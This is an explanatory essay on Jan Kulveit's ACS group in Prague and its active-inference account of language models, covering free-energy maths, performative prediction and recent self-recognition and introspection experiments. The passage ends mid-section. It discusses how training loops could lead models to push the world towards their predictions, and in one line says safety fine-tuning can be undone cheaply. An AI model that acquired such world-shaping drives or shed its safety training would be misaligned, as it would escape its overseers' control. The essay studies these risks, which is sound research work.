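# Active inference and hierarchical agency in the alignment work of Jan Kulveit and the ACS group in Prague

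## What is active inference, and who brought it into AI alignment?

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive and act, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. Their central claim is that perception and movement both reduce the mismatch between the input a brain predicted and the input it received. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, helped bring the theory into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. His group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), uses it to study whether a language model trained only to predict text will come to act on the world it predicts, and how to describe agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of its employees.

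### From predicting to acting

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a generative model, a model that can produce the data the brain expects to receive. It uses this model to send predictions towards the senses, such as how strongly a particular receptor will fire. Only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the signal, travels back. For decades, cognitive scientists had mostly pictured perception as a flow inwards. In that picture, light hits the receptors in the eye, a dense stream of signals enters the brain, and each layer turns it into something more abstract, until the last one holds something like the symbol "cup". Kulveit gave roughly this explanation in 2024 on Daniel Filan's podcast, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*.

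Active inference adds movement to this account. In Kulveit's example, I believe that in a few seconds I will be holding a cup of tea. My hand is empty, so there is a prediction error. If I could only perceive, I would have to drop the belief. Because I can also act, I can pick up the cup, which makes the belief true and removes the error. The word "inference" is in the name because the brain finds the movement by inferring what position my muscles are most likely to be in next, given that I will be holding the cup. Deeper layers specify the movement coarsely, and layers nearer the muscles fill in how far each fibre should contract.

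Filan thought this blurred a real distinction between beliefs, which are supposed to change to fit the world, and desires, which are supposed to make us change the world. He imagined a photograph of his hand holding the cup, lying next to the real cup. Looking at the photograph would also remove the error from his visual field, but it wouldn't get him any tea.

Kulveit replied that a still photograph would not fool a brain, because it does not fit the rest of the brain's model, but that a better illusion does. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter hides the subject's real hand and touches it in time with a visible rubber one. Subjects start to treat the rubber hand as their own, and even feel a bit of pain at first if someone attacks it with a knife. He also conceded that eyes and muscles differ, but placed the difference at the edge of the body. Muscles that could not contract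 and only reported their position would be one more sense organ to the brain. If they could also move slightly, and the brain predicted a contraction of 0.75 while the muscle was at 0.6, the muscle would close the gap. It would then be an actuator as well as a sensor, but most of the machinery behind it could stay the same.

I think that mostly settles the wiring question, but it doesn't explain why the brain kept 0.75 instead of revising it to 0.6.

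### Free energy

Friston's mathematics puts a number on the mismatch, the variational free energy:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, for instance whether there is a cup in the hand. The generative model is p, p(o) is the probability of the observation under that model, and p(s|o) is the belief about the state that follows from Bayes' rule after the observation. The brain's actual belief is q(s). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q. It measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The surprise, −ln p(o), is zero for an observation with probability 1 under the model and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01.

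There is a practical snag, which is that p(s|o) is often too expensive to compute. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, derive a form that avoids it. Write p(s|o) as p(o|s)p(s)/p(o), and the ln p(o) terms cancel:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s)) − E[ln p(o|s)]

where E is the average under q. The divergence now measures how far the belief has moved from its starting point, and the average measures how well the belief predicts the observation. Everything in this version comes from the model or from the belief itself, so a brain could plausibly work with it.

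To see what perception and action each do, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to holding the cup, and the hand feels a cup 95% of the time when it holds one and 5% of the time when it does not.

| Situation | Observation | q(holding) | Divergence from p(s\|o) | Surprise | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing done yet | hand feels empty | 0.90 | 0.735 | 1.966 | 2.701 |
| Perception revises the belief | hand feels empty | 0.32 | 0 | 1.966 | 1.966 |
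| Action takes the cup | hand feels a cup | 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.151 | 0.346 |

Perception changes q and leaves o alone. It can bring the divergence down to zero, but there it stops, since no change of mind makes the empty hand any less improbable under the model. Action changes o, and so it can reduce the surprise itself. (After taking the cup, a brain would also nudge its belief up to 0.99, which brings F down to 0.151.)

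### Why not sit in a dark room?

Kulveit told Filan that a system that only minimised prediction error would explore a bit to find out where its inputs come from, and otherwise try to make its surroundings more predictable. A dark, silent room would be predictable enough, and nothing in the basic equations pushes the system towards tea, food or warmth.

In the original active inference literature, fixed priors act as goals. A fixed prior is a belief that works like a goal because evidence does not update it. Kulveit considers the name very unfortunate, because a prior is normally a belief that one starts with and then revises.

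Body temperature is the standard example. If the model's prediction follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the surprise at a reading o is (o − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant that does not depend on o. Suppose the prediction is centered on 37 degrees with a spread of 0.5, and the reading is 36. The squared-error term is then 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2. An ordinary belief would move to 36, which would reduce the term to zero, but the person would keep getting colder with accurate expectations. A fixed prior stays at 37, so the term stays at 2 until the person puts on a jacket and the reading rises again.

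The term in this formula grows with the square of the gap, so a reading of 35 gives 8. It shrinks as the spread grows, so with σ at 1 instead of 0.5, the one-degree drop gives only 0.5. In this framework, wanting something more strongly amounts to predicting it with more confidence.

Where would fixed priors come from? Kulveit's guess is that evolution had solved most of the problem before there were large brains. Simple animals already regulated themselves through blood chemistry and old nerve circuits. When a general-purpose predictor came along, it was enough to feed it signals from those older systems and hold the beliefs about them fixed. DNA has too few bits to specify a career, he argues, but probably enough to specify food, mates, an intact body and perhaps high status. Experience supplies the rest. People learn that at ten degrees they usually wear a sweater outside, and this belief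 makes them pick up the sweater on the way out, though no gene mentions sweaters. (Kulveit had this mechanism in mind in a 2018 essay on minds as collections of agents, where he wrote of "agenty subparts".)

Filan asked why people differ so much if they all share the same few fixed priors. Kulveit answered that they have different training data. A child in a violent or unstable place learns different expectations about risk, and language and culture add further differences. That is plausible, but if a suitable learned belief can account for any behaviour, then observing the behaviour gives us little evidence for or against the theory.

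Kulveit predicted that if goals and expectations share the same machinery, wishful thinking should be built into how people think. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend should be more likely to mistake a stranger for that friend. He conjectures that many of the biases psychologists have catalogued result from this.

### How settled is the theory?

Kulveit distinguishes three parts of the theory. He thinks predictive processing is by now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. Active inference, which claims that the same equations also guide action, has strong proponents, but many people do not accept it. Friston and others are also trying to extend the theory to all living things and ground it in physics. Kulveit has doubts about this extension, and told Filan that the ambition to explain everything with free energy may be too bold.

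The technical literature also gives some reason for caution about the theory's account of action. I used the 0.9 in the cup example as both a forecast and a wish. Champion and colleagues argue that these must be two separate distributions, one for the observations the model predicts and one for the observations the agent prefers. Older papers wrote both as p(o), and at least one explicitly equated them. Champion and colleagues put the preferences outside the generative model, in what they call a target distribution. This clears up the confusion but removes some of the theory's appeal, since an agent with a model of the world and a separate statement of what it wants is fairly conventional.

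Variational free energy scores observations that have already arrived. To choose between actions, an agent also needs to score observations it has not yet received, and for this the theory uses a different quantity, the expected free energy. One version adds risk (how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones) to ambiguity (how unclear the observations would be even if the agent knew the state). Another rewards an action for the information it brings and for the preferred observations it leads to, which is one way to get the agent out of the dark room. Champion and colleagues examine four versions and ask whether they all follow from a single definition. They can derive all four from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but nobody has rigorously justified that starting point, and it restricts which preferences an agent can have when observations reveal the state only partly.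 Starting from risk over states does have a rigorous justification, but only two of the four versions follow from it.

So the theory has a clean definition for perception but no agreed one for choosing actions. Kulveit told Filan that active inference is not yet a theory one can write down in a textbook. He compared it to physics in the 1920s, when people were working out quantum mechanics and could not tell which formulations were equivalent, and concluded that the mess is not strong evidence that the whole theory is wrong. I agree, although the comparison is a little flattering. Physicists in the 1920s could check their equations against precisely measured spectral lines, and active inference has nothing comparable for its account of action.

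Kulveit favors active inference because he thinks alignment would have better chances with something like a physics of intelligent systems than with a collection of heuristics and experience. He does not insist that active inference is the only candidate, and he admits that his preference for it is partly aesthetic. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is general enough that one can read the equations of active inference as a special case of it.

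### The group in Prague

Kulveit describes himself on the forum LessWrong as a former physicist who studied phase transitions, networks and complex systems. He then became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on AI alignment and existential risk. After leaving the institute, he founded ACS.

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group announced itself in 2022, with Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak as its core members and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as its first collaborators. It belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University whose staff range from statistical physicists to anthropologists. A nonprofit operates alongside the group, partly to make competitive salaries possible.

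Its premise is that the future will contain many humans and many AI systems with some power each, and that the alignment problems between them will affect one another. Much of the earlier work considered one human and one AI, or assumed that the first very powerful AI would settle the politics afterwards. The group's counterexample is a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people, which will affect politics and geopolitics even if its makers control it perfectly. One reader objected under the announcement that the alignment problem between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, so the rest matter little by comparison. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, since the hardest problem can still depend on the others, but a group that holds the reader's view would spend its time very differently.

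The theory entered alignment most directly a year later, when Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models are an unusual kind of active inference system that barely perceives the effects of its own actions. Kulveit told Filan that the paper was motivated partly by alignment researchers repeatedly reinventing ideas that neuroscientists already had under other names. Clem von Stengel belongs to ACS, while Roman Leventov was at a separate organisation, the Gaia Consortium.

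ACS has stayed small. In 2024 Kulveit named Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, von Stengel and Nora Ammann as his collaborators, though Ammann was by then working mostly for PIBBSS, a fellowship programme she had co-founded. They spent most of their time on a mathematical model of agents with limited reasoning power, in the style of active inference, and on experiments in which language models negotiate. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* page lists the same people plus Marek Hudík, and includes active inference among the methods.

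The group's emphasis may have shifted since. In October 2025 ACS Research, as it now calls itself, advertised jobs in Prague, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The jobs covered the psychology of language models, the foundations of agency, and gradual disempowerment, the prospect that people slowly lose influence as institutions need them less. The advertisement does not mention active inference. Kulveit was still at the institute in 2026, when Czech Radio's *Hrozí, že kvůli AI přestanou státy potřebovat své občany* introduced him as a researcher on complex systems of humans and AIs.

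## Why might a text predictor come to change the world it predicts?

In 2023 many alignment researchers thought of a language model as a simulator, a system that imitates the processes that produced its training text but has no goals of its own. Such a model will write a thief's plan or a detective's plan to catch him, depending on which story opening it is given.

Kulveit told Filan that he worried about people basing safety proposals on this picture. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is a proposal of this general kind for getting useful work out of a powerful predictor by carefully choosing what it predicts. The paper assumes that each output is just the best prediction available, and that the model never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict.

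Kulveit thinks a pure predictor is unstable. Once its outputs affect the data it later learns from, he expects it to turn gradually into something that pulls the world towards its predictions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, April 2023) made this case, and *Predictive Minds* followed in November. The ideas in the April post were mostly Kulveit's, and Rose Hadshar did most of the writing. The post gives a confidence level for most of its steps, and the confidence falls as the argument goes on.

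### Simulators as generative models

The argument starts with a translation, which carries no confidence label.

| Simulator vocabulary | Predictive processing vocabulary |
| --- | --- |
| Simulator | Generative model |
| Loss on predicting the training data | Prediction error |
| Next token in the training data | Sensory input |
| Incentive to work out the "physics" behind the text | Learning a robust model of the world |
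| Generating a continuation step by step | Sampling possible courses of events from the model |

A token is a word or piece of a word. Kulveit and Hadshar found it hard to see any deep conceptual difference between the two columns. The pseudonymous researcher janus, who proposed the simulator view, agreed in a reply under the post.

The translation also suggests why language models make things up. Kulveit and colleagues ask us to imagine sensing nothing but overheard conversation, with the year and the speakers changing every few minutes. Someone says that she drew her sword and cried that heretics must die. This could come from a realistic account of a medieval world, a fantasy tale or someone playing a video game, and a listener who has to predict the next sentence must consider all three possibilities. Human senses take in one place at one time, so they keep correcting our guesses about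 where we are. Training text isn't tied to one place and time, so we should expect models to make some things up.

Kulveit and Hadshar list three remaining differences. The simulator view assumes that the model does not act on the world, while active inference also covers action. Brains learn continuously, whereas developers train a language model and then run it. And brains have fixed priors, which function as goals.

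### Outputs as actions

The post gives the label "Confident, borderline obvious" to its claim that language models do act. They have no hands, but their training data is text, and their outputs change what text exists. Between them, the post and the paper describe several paths:

- People publish model outputs on web pages.
- People ask a model for a plan and carry it out.
- Other programs take the model's output as input and act on it.
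- People learn a concept or a turn of phrase from a model and then use it themselves. If schools rely on models heavily, whole populations may converge on the same concepts.

Giovanni Pezzulo, who co-wrote a standard book on active inference, and his colleagues had argued that generative AI differs fundamentally from living things, which learn their models by acting purposefully on their surroundings. Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is mostly one of degree. A system can interact with the world without a tangible body, and they count every token in a conversation with a user as a micro-action.

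Whether a text predictor counts as an active inference system depends on whether the effects of its outputs feed back to the model. It is almost obvious that the outputs have effects, but this isn't enough, since a volcano also changes what people write about and nobody would call it an active inference system.

### Closing the loop

In 2023 they mostly did not. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, on old data, and little of what a model had done in use reached its successor. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this action-perception loop, here from loosest to tightest:

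1. People publish a model's outputs on the internet, developers fail to filter them out, and the next generation trains on them.
2. Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
3. The model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' responses updating it directly.

A tighter loop has a shorter delay, passes on more of the earlier model's weights, and draws a larger share of its training data from the model's own interactions. The authors add that successive models must be similar enough for one to identify with the next. They expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, since a model that learns from fresh data adapts faster. They label this step "Moderately confident" and note that the loop closes outside the model. The same weights could be in an open or a closed loop, depending on what people do with the text.

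Filan objected that the loop was already closed. Each token a language model produces joins the context, which the model reads before producing the next token. Filan suggested that this amounts to acting and then perceiving the result.

Kulveit partly agreed. He said the loop does close while the model runs, but by default nothing that happens during that time updates the model, so it resembles a short-term memory that never gets stored. Pre-training, the long first phase of learning from text, is far bigger and supplies most of the model's deep abstractions, but it contains no loop. He guessed, in what he called a super speculative claim, that a system that has only ever perceived will find it hard to learn about causes later. For instance, if a model invents some experts, their names become part of its context, and it cannot tell them apart from information it received. Kulveit compared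 this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which patients believe that someone else is moving their hands.

He also expected models to get better at agency and at understanding who they are if a conversation ran long enough. This concession matters because his answer to Filan assumes that models run only briefly compared with training and retain little from each run. That answer gets weaker as models work for longer stretches and keep notes.

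### What should a closed loop do?

The post labels its predictions "Speculative". One is that models will become more self-aware. A system that only receives data has no need for a concept of itself, because it caused none of the data. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which of the people on the screens is her. Knowing her own hair color would help, but waving a hand and seeing who waves is highly effective.

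Filan pointed out that she could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such clues work but said they were slower and less reliable. So action isn't necessary for self-knowledge, and the prediction is only that a tighter loop makes self-knowledge easier to gain.

The other prediction is that a model's beliefs will change the world to match them more closely. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine that a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model, and it spreads into papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on these, training reinforces whatever computation produces the explanation. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that none of this requires the model to want anything.

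A toy calculation, which comes from neither the post nor the paper, gives some idea of when such a pull occurs. Suppose a phrasing has a 50% share of the corpus, with a rival phrasing making up the rest. Developers fine-tune every generation of a model so that it uses the phrasing 80% of the time. A fifth of each new corpus is model text, and human writers copy the previous corpus. Then

new share = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × old share.

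The first row of the table follows this rule, and the others change one assumption each.

| Assumptions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Tends to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model always at 80%, humans copy the corpus | 50 | 56 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80 |
| Model only copies the corpus | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model at 80%, humans half copy and half keep to 50% | 50 | 56 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 60 |
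| Model nine-tenths copier, one-tenth at 80% | 50 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 80 |

A closed loop alone therefore does not produce a pull. The second row has a closed loop, but nothing changes because the model adds no habit of its own. The effect also depends heavily on the people. In the third row, they keep half of their old habits, and the phrasing levels off at 60%.

The 80% might come from later stages of training. Kulveit conceded to Filan that pre-training has no real equivalent of fixed priors, but suggested that later stages fix some of the model's beliefs. Filan doubted that these beliefs go very deep, because one can undo the safety fine-tuning of very large models for under a hundred dollars. Their depth hardly matters for the effect on the corpus, because a shallow habit spreads just as well as a deep one while the model is in use.

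Even before fine-tuning, real models copy imperfectly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) reviews a result from the study of language evolution, that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges to the learners' prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats a language model's training on its own output as such a chain. It builds on a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the model's prior biases, provided that its learning within a context approximates Bayesian inference. It also finds that some features of language change less steadily. The last row of the table matters because a slight bias ends up in the same place as a strong one if nothing resists it. The slight bias needs about 34 rounds to close half the gap, while the strong one needs about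 three. At one round a year, other influences on the language would probably outweigh the slight bias.

### Does training reward a model for changing its data?

In the first row, the model's own prediction error falls too. If it always gives the phrasing an 80% probability, its average surprise per choice is 0.92 at the start, 0.71 after three rounds and 0.50 in the end. Action also reduces prediction error in active inference, but here the developers introduced the habit and kept it, and nothing in the calculation selected it for this effect.

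Kulveit and Hadshar also write that with a tighter feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training data, training can select computations that reduce the loss by changing the world. janus agreed, replying that a model whose outputs affect its training data can lower its error by updating itself or by changing what it will observe. janus expected that without a fixed bias, such a model would come to make the world more predictable, pushing it in a quite different direction than animals and humans do. janus also saw a possible approach to alignment, in which developers would instill a belief that everything turns out fine by human values and then close the loop, but admitted that this would still require solving the full alignment problem.

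*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a later post from janus's own account, raises a serious difficulty with the claim. GPT-4 drafted most of the text, and the post thanks janus for reviewing it. The post separates three things people mean by calling a model short-sighted. The first is that the model doesn't take the future into account at all, but a language model has to do so to predict a good chess move. The second is that it optimizes only its prediction of the next token, but training also shapes its early computations to help with later tokens. The third is that it ignores the consequences of its own outputs, which the post calls consequence-blindness. Pre-training on human text is consequence-blind because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't change it.

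In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a model that has to predict two numbers in a row. If the first number is 0, the second is also 0, but if the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A model that could choose the first number would do better by choosing 0. In training, however, it receives the true first number whatever it guessed, so guessing 0 too often only makes it less accurate.

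The post adds that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when the training data includes text by language models, and that the effect of this is unclear. For simple predictors there is a theory of what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence what they predict, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes the default more likely. Write D(θ) for the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. A performatively stable model satisfies

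θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S),

and a performatively optimal one satisfies

θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, when that data is held fixed. The choice of the optimal model also takes into account how much each model's use makes the data easier to predict.

Their biased-coin example shows the gap. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces a probability of 1/2 + θ for heads, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a forecaster who starts at θ = 0 and retrains on the results moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. There, the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33, where the forecast is 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. This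 forecast is too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin less random.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining finds the stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data does not react too sharply to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that seek stable points end up at the worst possible loss when the model's effect on the data is counted. A method that exploited its influence on the world would be unlikely to do that.

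Language models do not have convex losses, so the convergence proof does not strictly cover them, but the reasoning about incentives carries over. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses scoring rules that include the one used to train language models. Under suitable conditions, repeatedly fitting a prediction while holding the outcomes fixed leads to a prediction that is accurate once made. There can be several such predictions; in the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, readers react, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. By the paper's formula, retraining from a forecast of 50% ends at 10%, and retraining from 70% ends at 90%. The starting forecast determines the result, and the model needs no preference for a world that is easier to predict.

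The copier in the second row of the table behaves the same way. If everybody used the phrasing, the copier's average surprise would drop from 0.69 to zero, but it keeps using the phrasing 50% of the time because no step of its training measures that gain.

Training reinforces the computation behind the explanation of the formula because the explanation is now in the data. It would do so just as strongly if a popular textbook had spread the explanation instead. Habits that spread survive retraining better than those that don't. This is a kind of selection, and Kulveit and Hadshar are right that it needs no intentions. But it favors outputs that people copy. If a model made human writing simpler in general without leaving copies of its own habits in it, ordinary training would not reinforce whatever in the model caused the change.

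A training step outside the loss function can still create this incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict on the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, even though their guesses kept changing their data. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to make the bad guess. The loss function had not changed, but the selection step compared learners on results that included the effects of their earlier guesses.

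An outer selection step is not always necessary. In another of their tests, a learner designed to maximize only its immediate reward played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so it should have defected every time. Under Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, it kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, so the algorithm credited cooperation with reward that came from the previous move.

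This counts against how Kulveit and colleagues rank the routes. They predict that a drive to modify the world will emerge purely from minimising prediction error, without anybody trying to make the model more like an agent. Even continuous learning, the route with the tightest feedback loop, would not reliably produce such a drive if each update treats the latest data as fixed. A looser loop might produce one if somebody selects models or outputs by how well things went afterwards. Users do some of this when they keep one answer and discard another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models such a loop, in which outputs shape what users like, users keep the outputs they like, and developers retrain the model on those outputs. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory of stable points to language models that help to produce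 their own training data, and treats stability as a sensible target for them.

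## Do today's language models behave as predictive minds?

Reinforcement learning can add the selection step that pre-training lacks. A model writes several answers, a program or a person scores them, and the developers adjust the weights so that answers like the highest-scoring ones become more likely. If the score comes at the end of a long task, training can favour an early output because of what it led to.

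### How far has the loop closed?

It depends on what one expects the loop to change. Some kinds of feedback alter a model's weights, and others only alter its context.

| What comes back to the model | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Scores for its own answers in reinforcement learning | Its weights, before release |
| Conversations with users, if developers fine-tune on them | The weights of a later version |
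| Its published text, if it enters a training corpus | The weights of successors and of other companies' models |
| Search results, tool outputs, notes from earlier sessions | Its context only |
| Continual learning from use | Its own weights, while people use it |

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues counted reinforcement learning and web search as minimal versions of the loop, with the reservation that neither let what a model did after its release change its weights. Saved notes partly get around this, since a model can read about its earlier mistakes, but it loses those lessons if somebody deletes the notes. Continual learning is still not the normal way to build a model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026) still described language models as systems that developers train offline.

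Reinforcement learning also differs from the loop in Friston's theory. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, typically trains the model only on the words it writes as the assistant. A model that searches the web during training learns to search better, but it is not directly trained to predict the results. In active inference, the same error signal is supposed to improve both action and prediction.

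Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation, so text written by models spreads further than the routes Kulveit and colleagues describe would suggest. A March 2026 post, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a competitor's model learns from Claude's text, it is unclear whether this closes the loop for Claude or for the competitor's model.

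### Predictions that other accounts share

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the most striking prediction is that minimising prediction error should be enough to learn a rich model of the world, because text reflects the world. They admit that this is obvious in hindsight. It counted against the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that produce text without any model of what it is about. It does not favour active inference over the simulator view, which already includes the same assumption.

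Their explanation of hallucination, that training text has no fixed vantage point, is more specific because it comes with two remedies. Developers could order training documents more systematically, so that the context stays stable for longer, and mark which text the model wrote itself. A drop in hallucinations after reordering the documents would be decent evidence for the explanation. The fact that models hallucinate is not enough, since anyone who thinks that models learn to continue text plausibly should expect some plausible falsehoods.

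Kulveit made a riskier prediction to Filan in 2024. He said that if a model infers what it is from text about AI systems, its best guess by default should be that it is ChatGPT, the assistant people had written about most. He thought this was already happening.

Models still misidentify themselves, though they now give a wider range of wrong names. For the March 2026 post, the author asked 102 models 32 questions, such as "What is your name?", in English and Chinese, with no system prompt stating their identity. Either 36 or 38 of them (the post gives both numbers) named a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so at a rate of 77%, and Kimi K2.5 at 39%. A larger sweep, *who do llms self identify as*, covered 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model erred in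 less than 1% of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude.

Distillation is the obvious rival explanation. It fits Kimi rather well, because when several of the Kimi models misname themselves, they say Claude 95–100% of the time. It fits Claude less well, which sometimes says in Chinese that it is Qwen or DeepSeek. A commenter under the March post added that models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their fine-tuning data, will claim to be Siri or Alexa, and it is hard to see how distillation could produce that. Some models seem to have no settled answer at all. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time and spread its answers over more than a dozen identities. (The serving software may matter too, since Claude Opus 4.8 misnamed itself significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own service.)

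So Kulveit was right about the phenomenon, and it shows that what people publish about AI assistants affects what later models say about themselves. But training on text is enough to produce this mistake. The model identifies itself as the most famous assistant in its training data, and it would do so even if it had never acted.

### Do models recognise their own words?

Large assistants can now distinguish text they wrote from text they read, which Kulveit's comparison with the delusion of control implied a language model could not do.

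Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to an even choice among roughly six tokens, and 0.02 nats on its own chat answers.

To test whether a model's own answers are just easy for any model to predict, the researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then had each model read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which had only been pre-trained, showed almost no difference in entropy between the same texts.

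OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, shows when the effect arises:

- After pre-training, it is essentially absent.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, it appears, but only for text in the assistant's turn.
- After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it appears wherever the text stands.
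- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, it is modestly larger.

Part of the mechanism looks much like prediction error. The network tracks how unlikely the latest token was under its previous prediction, and this signal changes the certainty of its next prediction. Post-trained models also select a topic before they write their first word. When the researchers started the answer on a different topic, the entropy of the models' predictions rose.

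The order of the training stages does not fit the active inference reading well, however. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough to produce self-recognition, though both can use text that the model did not write. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a simpler explanation. Training on the assistant's turns makes a model confident there, so it produces unsurprising tokens, which make it more confident still. The base model already shows a weak version of this, as its entropy falls while it writes if the sampling is not too random. So self-recognition arose as developers turned predictors into assistants, but perhaps not because the models saw the results of their own actions.

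A model can also recognise a sentence as its own without noticing that it is false. If reading its own words makes it more certain, it may even be less likely to drop an expert it has invented.

### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept, such as bread, to the numbers a network computes while it processes text. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude models sometimes did, and could sometimes name the concept.

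*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines this ability at different stages of training. The base version of Gemma3-27B said yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. After fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo-3.1-32B said yes 11.5 percentage points more often without an injection than with one. After DPO, it said yes 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one.

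The researchers then retrained the fine-tuned checkpoint in several ways to find out what DPO had contributed. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a difference of +14.4 points. Training on only the better answers gave −13.5, and swapping the labels so that the worse answer counted as better gave −21.8. The subject matter of the pairs hardly mattered. Active inference gives no reason to expect that comparing good and bad answers on unrelated topics would teach a model to notice tampering.

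ACS ran its own version in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which Kulveit co-authored. The researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. The words of the first part were fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the answer from odd things it had said and had to rely on its stored internal states.

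When the prompt gave no explanation, the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Adding a document that explained how a model might reach its earlier states raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. Even without the document, the researchers could read the signal in the later layers, but it faded just before the output. In the best condition, the model's choice from a list of nine concepts carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, although it never picked cats or bread correctly.

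Accuracy varied erratically with the prompt. A vague question about whether a concept seemed salient, preceded by meaningless filler text, gave 84% accuracy, against 70% for the correct description with the explanatory document. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen was about as accurate when the prompt included the false claim that its weights had been retrained, so it apparently could not identify what kind of change had occurred.

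That last result fits the criticism by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Earlier experiments had compared injections with ordinary text, so a model could pass by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that its internal state had been changed. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. This suggests that the models detect oddities in general rather than injections specifically. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a report depends on internal states an outsider cannot see, and their experiment is consistent with general oddity detection. They did not vary the training, so their experiment also cannot show whether a tighter loop improves self-knowledge.

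### What does feedback teach a model about itself?

Geiping did vary the feedback. He borrowed the idea of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. His models route each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and he trained the models to answer questions about this routing, such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The Qwen model he used has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right one time in 256.

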